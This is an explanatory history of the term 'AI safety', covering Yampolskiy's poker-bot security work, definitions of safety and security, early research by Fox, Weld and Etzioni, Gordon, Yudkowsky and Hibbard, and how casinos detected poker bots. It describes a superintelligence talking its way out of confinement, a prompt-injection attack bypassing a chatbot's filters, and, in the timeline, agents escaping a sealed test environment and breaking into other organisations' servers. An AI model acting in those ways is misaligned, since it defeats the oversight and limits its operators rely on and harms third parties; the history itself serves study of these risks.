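# Early AI safety as computer security: poker bots, game-playing agents and the origins of the term "AI safety"

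## The usual account of where "AI safety" came from

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harms range from a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian to a future machine escaping human control, and some writers use the term only for the most extreme harms. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses "AI existential safety" for work on risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse. Since 2023, governments have used the term "AI safety" in the names of summits and institutes. Most accounts credit one person with coining it.

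The term "AI safety" is usually credited to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The university's news service, UofL News, has published the fullest version of the story. Its *Q&A* (2024) says he coined the term in a 2011 publication. In the interview, Yampolskiy traces his interest to his doctorate on online poker security, which he finished in 2008. Bots, programs that play in place of people, were a nuisance for online casinos, so he developed algorithms to detect them and keep them out. He then realised that the bots were "only going to get better", and that the subject would matter a great deal once AI made real progress. UofL News' *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) says he "literally coined the term".

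The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, gives more detail in its online biography, *Professor Roman V. Yampolskiy*. Yampolskiy's dissertation at the University at Buffalo was *Intrusion Detection Using Spatial Information and Behavioral Biometrics*. The 2011 publication was *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*, which he presented at a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki, Greece. Springer printed it in a 2013 volume, so some writers cite it under that year. Closer To Truth, an interview series on science and philosophy, words the claim a little more carefully in its profile *Roman Yampolskiy*, where he is "widely credited" with the term.

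Accounts of Yampolskiy's coinage vary. The programme notes to The Diary Of CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), a podcast interview, date it to 2010. Two older biographies leave it out. One introduces *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The interview is about the 2011 paper, but the biography covers his work in biometrics, forensics and games and doesn't mention a new term. The other is the University of Louisville's *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*, a faculty page that presents his 2018 book on AI safety and security as his newest. These omissions prove little, but they suggest that the coinage became a standard part of his biography some years after the paper.

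### Three claims in one story

The usual account combines claims about a word, a motive and a rivalry. These are best considered separately because different evidence bears on each.

The claim about the term is that Yampolskiy coined "AI safety" in 2011. A single earlier use in print would refute it. The claim is also complicated because Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, calls his new field "AI Safety Engineering" rather than "AI safety".

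The claim about the motive is that the concern grew out of security work on game bots, which are programs that break the rules of an online game by playing in place of a human or advising one. The main evidence is Yampolskiy's own recollection, sixteen years after his doctorate. His dissertation gives it some support, because in it he extended his methods from recognising human players to recognising software agents. That shows he was interested in telling programs apart from people, but not that he feared what programs might become.

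In the usual account, AI safety replaced its rival, machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that follow moral principles or reason about them. The obvious evidence is the paper's subtitle, but one researcher can reject an approach without others abandoning it, so the claim depends on what other researchers did afterwards.

Each of these claims could be true without the other two. Yampolskiy could have been the first to use the phrase "AI safety" and still have caught the worry from someone else. His statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy* page lists a fellowship at MIRI in 2010, a year before the paper, and by then MIRI's people had been writing about dangerous AI for roughly a decade. Poker bots could have set him thinking even if other people had been using the phrase for years without his noticing. Machine ethics could have lost ground to safety engineering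 whoever named AI safety and whatever had worried that person. It could equally have carried on while AI safety grew up beside it, among people who never saw themselves as choosing between the two.

Even if Yampolskiy coined the term "AI safety" and came to it from poker, the researchers who now use it may not have got the term or their concerns from him. David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, recalls that people worried about human extinction from AI adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they wanted a broader and more respectable label that also covered things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger belongs to that community, and his account is also a participant's memory, but by his account the term spread for reasons unrelated to online casinos.

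### Safety and security

Whether AI safety came out of computer security depends partly on what "safety" and "security" mean. German and Spanish each use one word for both. Engineers writing in English usually distinguish them by whether someone intends the harm.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to what he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong in transit. This is a safety problem because nobody meant to damage the message, and the checksum deals with it.

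Protecting the message becomes a security problem when an adversary, Eve, wants to change it, because she can adapt to the defense. The checksum is useless against her, since she can rewrite the text, run the public formula herself and attach the matching number. Alice needs a message authentication code, whose formula takes in both the text and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve cannot work out the right number for her forgery.

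The same split applies to AI. Bad medical advice that a chatbot gives because of gaps in its training data is a safety failure, while it is a security failure if an attacker plants instructions in the chatbot's input to bypass its filters and make it write malicious code.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety from security slightly differently. In their account, safety typically means protecting the outside world from the system, and security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They also explain why safety engineers can rely largely on failure statistics while security engineers plan for the worst case. A safety engineer may tolerate a fault that chance triggers one time in a million, but an attacker who controls the trigger can set it off every time.

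Not everyone wants to distinguish safety from security. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposes a single definition to cover both in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020). She points out that definitions are man-made and says the useful question is which of them leads to better solutions. Usage also varies within AI. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter, while Qi and colleagues cite security writers who treat AI safety as part of AI security. The meaning of the claim "AI safety came from security" therefore depends on how the writer defines both terms.

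Security people begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. In an online poker room, the attacker might be a customer who runs a bot on a home computer to win money from the other players. The bot can read the table, calculate odds and click buttons all night, but it cannot see anyone else's cards, because the casino's server does not send them. Each part of the model suggests a defence. For instance, the casino may be able to detect a bot by the hours it plays.

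Yampolskiy's later worry needs a threat model with a different adversary. A poker bot is a tool used by a person with an ordinary motive, whereas a very capable AI may itself be the thing to guard against. Yampolskiy's 2011 paper treats keeping such a system sealed off from the world as a computer security problem. On Lin and colleagues' definitions it would mostly count as safety, since the adversaries they list are hackers, criminal organisations, states and insiders, and they class harm from a machine with the wrong objectives as unintended. The research that UofL News describes covers both safety and security, because it considers that a superintelligent system might do immense harm by its own choice, through a coding mistake or under malicious direction.

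### From better bots to existential risk

A poker bot is a narrow AI, one that plays cards and does nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do the full range of human intellectual work. MIRI (2014) defined it by comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. An AGI would pursue its goals across a very wide range of situations in the world as consistently as Deep Blue worked towards a win from any arrangement of pieces on the board. A superintelligence is a system far beyond human ability in most fields.

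Many writers expect AI to surpass human intelligence by improving itself. If a machine can design AI systems as well as a human engineer can, it can design its own successor, and each successor may be a slightly better designer than the last. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) traces the idea of this "intelligence explosion" to papers that the mathematician I. J. Good published between 1959 and 1970. Self-improvement makes safety difficult because a safeguard in the original machine has to survive every redesign, including those that no human checks.

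An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the 2024 interview, Yampolskiy describes it as "everyone dies". He uses a separate category, suffering risks, for futures in which people would wish they were dead.

These ideas matter for judging the poker story, because improvement in poker bots does not by itself lead to extinction. A better bot wins more money, and a perfect one might put online poker out of business, which would hurt casinos but change little for everyone else. To reach a threat to humanity, Yampolskiy had to add generality and self-improvement, and both ideas were in circulation long before he wrote his dissertation. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) makes a similar point in its abstract, which says that safety failures of narrow AI are moderately serious, like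 failures in cybersecurity, while failures of general AI have a fundamentally different impact. (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) So the poker work could have given Yampolskiy the habit of treating programs as opponents, but his fear of extinction would still have needed ideas from elsewhere.

### How Texas hold'em works

The poker discussed here is Texas hold'em. Players compete against each other for a pot of chips and the casino takes a small cut, so it loses income when honest players suspect bots and leave.

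Two players start the pot with small forced bets, and each player receives two private cards. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up three shared cards (the flop), and the players bet again. Another round of betting follows the fourth shared card (the turn) and the fifth (the river). The remaining players then show their cards, and the best five-card hand made from a player's own two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot.

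When the action reaches a player, the main choices are these:

- Fold: give up the hand, along with any chips already in the pot.
- Check: stay in without adding chips, which is possible only if there is no bet to match.
- Call: match the current bet.
- Raise: increase the bet, so that the others must match the new amount or fold.

Bluffing works in poker because the last player left wins without showing any cards if everyone else folds, which is also why playing styles vary so much. With the same two weak cards, a cautious player folds nearly every time and an aggressive one often raises. Each hand has up to four rounds of betting, a long session has hundreds of hands, and the casino's server logs every decision. Yampolskiy's experiments used such records like a signature to check whether the person or program playing was the one who normally played on that account.

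### Main events, 1990 to 2026

- 1994: The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni publish "The First Law of Robotics", on software agents that avoid doing harm.
- 1998: Diana Gordon presents "Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers" at a machine learning conference. Yampolskiy later cites it as concrete work already under way in his proposed field.
- About 2001: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became MIRI, introduces the name "Friendly AI" for advanced AI designed to be benevolent to humans.
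- 2006: The magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* prints a group of papers on machine ethics.
- 2008: Yampolskiy completes his doctorate and joins the University of Louisville.
- 2010: Yampolskiy is a fellow at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute.
- 2011: Yampolskiy proposes "AI safety engineering" in Thessaloniki.
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. At about this time "AI alignment", making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, comes into use as a name for the field.
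- 2016: Dario Amodei and colleagues publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", on accidents in machine learning systems.
- 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, and the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes.
- 2025: An international team of 96 experts publishes the first *International AI Safety Report*. Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- 2026: OpenAI agents escape the sealed environment of a cybersecurity test and break into the servers of other organisations, among them the AI platform Hugging Face.

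## Research on safe AI before 2005: expert systems, software agents and Friendly AI

By the time Yampolskiy finished his doctorate on poker security in 2008, other researchers had been working on the problem of harmful AI systems for almost two decades. In London, John Fox and his colleagues built decision aids for cancer doctors. In the United States, Daniel Weld, Oren Etzioni and Diana Gordon studied software agents, which are programs that plan and act on a user's behalf. Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the Singularity Institute, wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. They worried about different harms, but almost none of them had an attacker in mind. That counts against any account in which AI safety grew out of computer security, at least if security means defence against an opponent.

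### Expert systems in medicine

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts. By 1990 they were spreading in medicine and industrial process control. In *Safe expert systems*, an editorial in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, Fox (1990) described a growing concern that they would make catastrophic errors and, worse, cause catastrophes that nobody could explain afterwards. The BBC had broadcast a programme on the dangers in 1989. Fox also noted calls to restrict unsupervised systems wherever lives were at stake, citing a report from a committee chaired by Margaret Boden.

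Fox thought AI researchers had worked hard on inference but neglected decisions. A program may correctly infer that a patient probably has an infection, but whether to start a toxic drug now or wait for another test also depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how much information the test would add. Copying human experts wouldn't solve this problem, because psychologists had shown that experts misjudge probabilities and forget relevant facts. But good experts know the limits of their knowledge and can tell when a general rule doesn't apply, and Fox thought classical decision theory offered little help in building a machine with those abilities.

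He therefore set out what a safe decision system would need. To perform well, it should cope with poor data, recognise what kind of decision a situation calls for, and change its aims as events develop. To keep its decisions accountable, people had to be able to find out why a decision led to an error, and a skilled supervisor should be able to overrule the machine where practical. Both of these safeguards require the system to lay out its options, data, assumptions and goals for inspection.

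Fox published again on the safety of expert systems in 1993, and in the same period he set up a project to build them, called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). One year in, the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that RED had £1.3 million over three years from a British government programme on safety-critical systems. The Imperial Cancer Research Fund, where Fox worked, was to build a system for managing cancer patients. Lloyd's Register planned one for assessing the safety of ships and nuclear power stations, and a law firm was studying who would be legally liable if things went wrong. RED's programs would choose between options by weighing the arguments for and against each one. Researchers at Queen Mary and Westfield College were looking for ways to represent general safety concepts, such as "fail-safe", inside the program, so that the partners could add what they called a safety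 argumentation manager.

That component is central to what Fox meant by active safety management. Most safety engineering happens before release, when engineers test a product and fix what they find. Under active safety management, the system also keeps checking for hazards while in use. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson list this "explicit hazard management" as one of four approaches to safety in medical software. The others are careful software engineering, quality control of the medical content, and documentation thorough enough for outsiders to review.

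Cancer treatment shows why checks before release might not be enough. In 1994, *Safety and decision support in oncology*, by Hammond, Harris and colleagues, analysed a prototype for cancer doctors and explained that many of the drugs are toxic and that there are a great many treatment protocols. No designer can list every dangerous combination of drug, dose and patient. A later European project, described in the EU's research database CORDIS, planned to deal with unforeseeable hazards using "safety axioms", a technique it took from Hammond's work. A general rule against any treatment that worsens a condition the patient already has, for example, could catch a bad interaction with a drug that hospitals adopted years after the software was written.

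By 2000 Fox and Subrata Das had put the ideas into a book, *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*. Fox (2001) summarised it in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, a message to a researchers' mailing list. The book presents PROforma, a language for specifying clinical decisions and care plans. Fox's group based it on formal logic because they wanted design tools that could give some guarantee of quality. *Guest Editorial* (Robertson, 1997) had earlier introduced a journal issue on the safety of knowledge-based systems. One paper in the issue dealt with neural networks. Engineers often cannot prove what these networks will do and have to argue from statistics, including estimates of how a network will handle inputs unlike those it trained on.

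Industry mostly ignored active safety management. In *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview for MIRI (Muehlhauser, 2014), Fox said he had expected AI companies to behave like drug companies, which everyone assumes must show that a product is safe and effective before selling it. He now thought this had been naive. Commercial suppliers concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and safety "always takes a back seat". Proving that a product is safe costs money, and the tests may reveal that it doesn't work very well. Regulators make drug companies run those tests, but nobody was making AI companies do so. Fox also said that software developers tended to assume the worst case wouldn't happen, or that it would be somebody else's responsibility if it did.

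Fox was explaining why others had passed over his own ideas, so his account should be read with some caution. But he and Thomson had earlier observed that many clinical decision systems seemed to rely on disclaimers for legal protection. This is consistent with his account, because a vendor that can disclaim responsibility has little reason to pay for a hazard monitor.

By the definitions in the previous section, Fox's work is about safety. The dangers he described are design errors and their side effects on people: faulty programming, medical knowledge that recommends the wrong treatment, and doctors who lose their skills because they rely on the machine. The supervisor's override is likewise meant to correct mistakes. Fox mentioned misuse in passing, but none of his requirements deals with someone who deliberately feeds the system false data.

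### Weld and Etzioni's planner

A medical system like Fox's usually advises a doctor, who can ignore it, but a software agent acts by itself and can cause damage even when it follows an order exactly. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up. The paper's title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms" and asked how to define "harm" so that a program could check for it.

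One option was to give the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world, and have it search for the plan with the best score. They objected that in the worst case the agent would have to examine every possible plan. They also thought it would be too slow for the agent to prove in a general logic of time that each action was harmless. Instead, they chose a weaker language of constraints that ordinary planning programs could handle, and accepted any plan that met the constraints and achieved the goal.

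The stronger of their two constraints is *dont-disturb*. Suppose a plan consists of *n* actions, which take the world from its initial state W₀ through W₁ and so on to Wₙ. The plan satisfies *dont-disturb*(C) if everything that makes C true at the start stays that way after every action:

if C holds of an object in W₀, then C holds of it in Wⱼ, for every *j* from 1 to *n*.

The agent only has to avoid adding violations of C; it doesn't have to make C true. If C says that all of a user's files must be private and one of them is already public, the agent can leave that file alone. Any set of *dont-disturb* constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Safety rules written as plain requirements, by contrast, may contradict each other, and no general procedure can detect every such conflict.

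The second constraint, *restore*, requires the agent to tidy up after itself. It may uncompress a file to read it, for instance, but must compress it again before it finishes. Weld and Etzioni gave human orders priority over *restore* but not over *dont-disturb*, so an agent must refuse an order that it can only carry out by breaking a *dont-disturb* constraint.

The disk-cleaning example shows how the planner uses the stronger constraint. The user imposes a rule that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. The planner, looking for ways to free up space, considers deleting a document called paper.tex. Before adding any action to its plan, it compares each effect of that action with each constraint and works out when they would conflict. Deleting paper.tex makes "still exists" false, so the action breaks the rule if there is no copy on tape. The planner then has four possible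 responses:

- Disavow: accept the action if its effect was already true at the start. This fails here, because paper.tex exists.
- Confront: if the action does harm only under some condition, make sure that the condition is false. This fails too, because deletion removes the file under all conditions.
- Evade: arrange matters so that the constraint still holds after the action. Here the agent can copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it.
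- Refuse: drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

So the agent either archives the document first or finds something else to delete. Checking an action against a constraint takes little computation, which grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni were less sure how much computation planning would take overall, since ruling out easy plans may lead to a much longer search, possibly one that never ends.

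They were also doubtful about the second half of Asimov's law, which forbids harm through inaction. An agent that tried to protect people from themselves might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work, and they guessed that users would find it "extremely annoying".

The danger in Weld and Etzioni's paper comes from the side effects of an agent's plan. Its assumptions rule out an adversary, because the agent has complete and correct information and nothing in the world changes except through the agent's own actions. On a real shared computer, someone could wipe the tape between the backup and the deletion. Weld and Etzioni named the static world and complete information as the most important assumptions to relax. In 2009 the edited volume *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* reprinted the paper, so at least the volume's editors saw it as related to security,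 even though its model had no adversary.

A bigger weakness is that somebody has to write the constraints. The rule about files only covers whether a file exists, so an agent could obey it by emptying paper.tex and leaving a blank document. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued more generally in a slide titled *Asimov's Laws in 1942* that laws are always ambiguous and that nobody should want a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. Weld and Etzioni's planner had no reason to look for loopholes, but it also didn't understand why the user valued the document.

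### Gordon's agents that learn

Weld and Etzioni's planner checks a plan before carrying it out. At the US Naval Research Laboratory, Diana Gordon asked what happens when the agent later changes the plan through learning. Agents need to adapt because designers cannot foresee everything they will meet, but adapting can undo a guarantee that engineers established before release. Gordon introduced her approach in the 1998 conference paper and developed it at length in a journal article, *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), which she presented as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

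Gordon wrote each agent's plan as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker can then search every state the plan can reach and report whether a given property always holds. If it doesn't, the checker produces a counterexample. In Gordon's scheme, engineers verify and repair the plan before they release the agent. After release, the agent changes its plan as it learns and checks the plan again. If the check fails, the agent repairs the plan or tries a different change.

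Gordon's running example is a planetary mission. A far rover collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which carries them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. One property to check is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. Another is that whenever the far rover delivers something, the lander eventually receives something. Gordon's model checker found that the combined plan has these properties. She remarks that most readers couldn't tell from the diagrams whether it does, even though each machine's plan has only a few states.

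If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander might adapt by deleting "transmit" from its list of actions. Gordon proved that this kind of deletion needs no new check, because it only removes possible sequences of behaviour, and those that remain have already passed the check. Adding new behaviour may require a new check, since it can create sequences that nobody has examined.

For changes without such a guarantee, Gordon wrote faster checking methods that concentrate on the parts of the plan affected by the change. Speed matters because the time a full check takes grows exponentially with the number of agents, and an agent in the field may have to act quickly. In one test, her method ran up to half a billion times faster than checking everything from scratch.

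In this work the danger is that learning will break a verified property. Gordon's agents cooperate, and none of them is trying to defeat the checker. Her applications include security. She suggested that antivirus programs might one day evolve better ways of fighting viruses, and that someone would need to make sure they didn't evolve virus-like behaviour themselves. Even there, the check guards against the defender's own program rather than against the virus writer.

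Yampolskiy's 2011 paper cites Gordon's 1998 paper and two of her later ones, from 2003 and 2004. Her work closely resembles his own proposal, which mainly challenged researchers to build self-improving systems whose every generation can produce a proof of its own safety. Gordon had shown how to do something like this for small plans, but her agents changed their plans without changing the model checker. A machine that redesigned itself completely might change the checker too, and the property to check would be far harder to write down than "never deliver while the lander is transmitting".

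### Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and later renamed MIRI, began with machines of that kind. Its concerns had a long history outside mainstream AI research. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline Luke Muehlhauser published under his online name, includes a 1970 argument by I. J. Good that people couldn't count on switching off an ultraintelligent machine. The machine might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that confining such a machine would fail as well. If it thought a million times faster than the people confining it, then over years of its own time it would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

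Yudkowsky (2001) built on the same assumption in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document that the institute published in June of that year. He defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real plans in pursuit of goals. He expected such systems to improve far beyond the human level, perhaps quickly, so any safeguard that depended on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false would eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force, which left only the option of building one that had the right goals.

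The standard worry, both then and later, was an AI that took its goal too literally. In an example Yudkowsky discusses, people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware, killing everyone. This is the same failure as the disk-cleaning softbot's, on a vastly larger scale. Weld and Etzioni would have added a constraint. Yudkowsky argued that because everyone who hears the story immediately recognises the outcome as unfriendly, the human mind must contain whatever is needed to make that judgement. If designers could build an AI that fully understood what people use to make it, they might not need a list of prohibitions.

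He wanted this understanding to go deeper than the designers' instructions. Ideally, a Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one of its programmers was wrong about what that was, and a perfect one would do so even if all of them were. This is more ambitious than anything in Fox, Weld and Etzioni, or Gordon, who all left people to decide what counts as safe. It brings Friendly AI close to machine ethics, an approach Yampolskiy later rejected in a subtitle. But if the machine disagrees with all its programmers, they have no simple way to tell whether it has understood human values better than they do or has gone wrong.

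Yudkowsky thought the danger came from wrong goals rather than hostility, and the machine in his Riemann example bears no grudge against anyone. He blamed science fiction and human social instincts for the picture of AI as an enemy waiting to rebel, and titled one section "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude". Still, he wanted safeguards that would hold however intelligent the machine became, and he thought its builders should keep a "professionally paranoid awareness" of the risks. Security engineers also plan for the worst case, but when they expect to be outwitted they normally strengthen the barriers around a system, and Yudkowsky had concluded that barriers were the wrong thing to rely on.

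### Hibbard's dispute with the institute

Hibbard agreed that very intelligent machines would be dangerous but thought the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had misjudged the source of the danger. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), a message to two mailing lists, began with politics. Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress produced would be unworkable. He expected safety to come from the brightest researchers, who would be working on the most advanced projects and would be best able to handle the problem.

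Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, so the corporations and governments that owned them would choose their values, not the researchers. Corporations would want profits, and governments would want political and military power. Scientists' good intentions wouldn't prevent this, because wealthy organisations could hire them or buy their work, and a government could seize the work and forbid them to publish it. He recalled that the authorities had done this to cryptography research in the 1970s. He argued that only a public movement for regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, could make such organisations serve everyone's interests.

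Hibbard's technical objections followed from his political one. The institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, and left the programmers or the AI to settle what they meant. An organisation building an AI could therefore define them to suit itself. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky's full definition of friendliness did not solve this, because it required the AI to analyse the minds of most of humanity, which only a superintelligence could do. Until the AI reached that level, it would be learning from values that its owners had picked.

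In response, the institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation for safe AI, and he wrote one, along with a clarification. His own objection now applied to him, since an inspector can only enforce a rule about an AI's values if the rule defines them precisely. The argument then spread across the mailing lists. One defender of the guidelines said they concerned minds that would work out their own values. Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought that much of the disagreement was about how fast the change would happen. This makes sense, because a law takes years to pass and would be of little use if a machine went from human level to superintelligence in a week.

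Hibbard's account is partisan. He accused the institute's supporters of contempt for ordinary people and compared them to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. But he was right that Yudkowsky disliked regulation. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation with a minus sign and selective support for particular projects with a plus.

Hibbard also came closer than the others to writing a threat model. But the opponents he described were the companies and states that would own the machines, and passwords and sealed rooms do not protect against an owner.

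## Keeping bots out of online games, 2000 to 2010

Online casinos had to deal with customers who let programs play poker for money, more ordinary opponents than the corporations and governments Hibbard feared. These customers broke the rules on purpose and changed tactics whenever a casino found a way to enforce them. Efforts to stop them were computer security in the strict sense, and included the work that Yampolskiy later described as the start of his interest in AI safety.

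### What poker bots could do

Online poker boomed after 2003, when the accountant Chris Moneymaker entered a $40 internet tournament and went on to win $2.5 million at the World Series of Poker. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot* (Kushner, 2005) reports that two years later an estimated 1.8 million people were playing poker for money online every month. The article describes WinHoldEm, the first self-playing poker program on general sale, and its author, Ray Bornert, who had written software for online casinos. WinHoldEm scanned the screen to read the cards and chips, ran the data through yes-or-no formulas chosen by the user, and then folded, called or raised. In its first real test, it played through the night while Bornert slept and won $30.

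Most bots did worse than that. In a 2004 report for MSNBC, Darse Billings, who led the design of a much stronger research program at the University of Alberta, said that writing a program to beat a table of experienced players was "no trivial task", and his own program could only handle two-player games. The general manager of PartyPoker, then the biggest poker site, said he would be happy to play against a bot and take its money. *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (Dance, 2011) reported that Billings, who had gone on to work for two large poker sites, still thought more than 90 per cent of bots were losing money.

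A bot that wins only slightly can still be worth a lot, because it doesn't get tired and its owner can run many copies. Gautam Rao, a professional player, calculated for MSNBC that a bot playing two tables at each of 25 casinos could make $1,000 an hour at medium stakes, or only $20 an hour from each table.

Rao also doubted that the casinos wanted to get rid of bots. A casino takes its cut of every pot whether the players are people or programs, so he expected the sites to ignore bots until other customers lost confidence. A bot seller later told Dance that one site was giving up at least $70,000 a month by banning his customers. The seller had an obvious interest in saying so, but the sites did have a financial incentive to tolerate bots.

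### Bots that share their cards

WinHoldEm also came in a "Team Edition", which let several users at the same table see one another's cards. This kind of collusion is a more serious threat than a single bot. A better player can beat a good bot that plays alone, but skill doesn't help much against a team that shares information nobody else at the table has.

Suppose nine bots sharing their cards play against one human. Before the flop, a player working alone has seen two of the 52 cards, so any given opponent could hold 1,225 different two-card hands. The nine bots have seen 18 cards between them, which leaves only 561 hands that the human could hold. They also know more about which shared cards can still appear. Only the bot with the best hand needs to stay in to the end, while the others can fold or raise the bet that the human must match.

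*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) calls card sharing "cheating", because it brings in information from outside the game, and keeps the word "collusion" for partners who help each other through their betting without revealing their cards. In its experiment, programs played a shortened version of three-player hold'em in which two players valued each other's winnings at 90 per cent of their own. Even without sharing cards, these partners gained an average of 53 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand compared with a strategy that didn't collude. That is about five big blinds every hundred hands, which would give a human player a steady long-term profit. Partners who can see each other's cards should do at least as well, since they can ignore what they see.

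Casinos banned bots and collusion, but they could not stop two players from talking on the phone. *Online Poker and Unenforceable Rules*, a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), made this point in reply to the MSNBC report. It predicted that bots and collusion would eventually drive lone human players out of all but the cheapest games.

### How operators looked for bots

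*Embedded Noninteractive Continuous Bot Detection* (Yampolskiy and Govindaraju, 2008) listed the checks that game operators were known to use. An operator's software could search the player's computer for well-known bot programs. It could also look for suspiciously regular reaction times, sessions of more than 12 hours without a break, or clicks that always landed on the same pixel. Operators could also start a conversation in the chat window to see whether the player made sense, as Moneymaker himself did between hands.

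These checks catch careless bots, but bot makers soon began hiding their programs from scans and making the bots' behaviour less regular. Kushner describes how this happened with WinHoldEm, which Bornert put on sale in early 2004. Within weeks, sites were scanning for it and throwing out its users, who then looked for ways around the scans. By 2005 PartyPoker reportedly had 100 employees looking for bots.

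In the best-documented case of the period, Bryan Taylor, a professional player, noticed that three of his regular opponents on PokerStars played in oddly similar ways. PokerStars investigated and shut down the bots he had identified in July 2010. According to Dance, the company found ten bots in all, returned more than $57,000 to players who had lost money to them, and later gave Taylor a job. That October, another large site, Full Tilt, froze accounts that were using a bot from Shanky Technologies. Shanky said the site had banned more than 400 of its customers and seized over $50,000 of their money. Shanky had sold 5,000 copies of the program since early 2008, so many more were presumably in use elsewhere.

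### Naor's conditions for an automated test

Operators could also make players prove that they were human. The computer scientist Moni Naor had suggested this for websites in a 1996 manuscript, *Verification of a human in the loop*. Before a site processed a request, the user would have to solve a problem that people find easy and that the best known programs often get wrong. Naor called this a kind of Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by how well it could pass for a person in conversation. In Naor's version, the judge is a computer. These tests later became known as CAPTCHAs, for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". The classic example asks the user to type distorted letters.

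Yampolskiy and Govindaraju give four conditions from Naor's work that a good test should meet:

- A computer can generate many problems automatically, along with their solutions.
- People can solve any of the problems quickly and with few mistakes, and can answer with a menu choice or a few typed characters.
- The best known AI programs fail a significant share of the time, even if their programmers know exactly how the test generates its problems.
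- The problem is short to describe and takes up little space on the screen.

A computer can mark a test that computers can't pass, because it starts with the answer. It picks some letters at random and draws a distorted picture of them, which is much easier than recovering the letters from the picture.

The condition about AI programs makes this a security test. Like a cryptographer, the designer assumes that the attacker knows everything about the method except the random choices behind each problem. But the condition only refers to the best programs known at the time, so a CAPTCHA stops working once AI can do the task it relies on.

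### Human presence and human play

A casino player who passes a CAPTCHA may still be using a bot to play. In *Keeping Bots out of Online Games*, a 2005 paper from the Palo Alto Research Center, Golle and Ducheneaut distinguished two things an operator might try to guarantee. "Human presence" means that the game requires some input from a person, though a bot may do everything else. "Human play" means that a person provides all the input, with no help from a bot.

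Guaranteeing that a human is present is weaker but still useful, because if every poker bot needs a human "baby-sitter", an owner can run only as many bots as people can look after. CAPTCHAs can provide some assurance of presence, but Golle and Ducheneaut pointed out two drawbacks. CAPTCHAs interrupt the game, and a bot can forward them to low-paid workers anywhere in the world, so the person who solves them needn't be the player.

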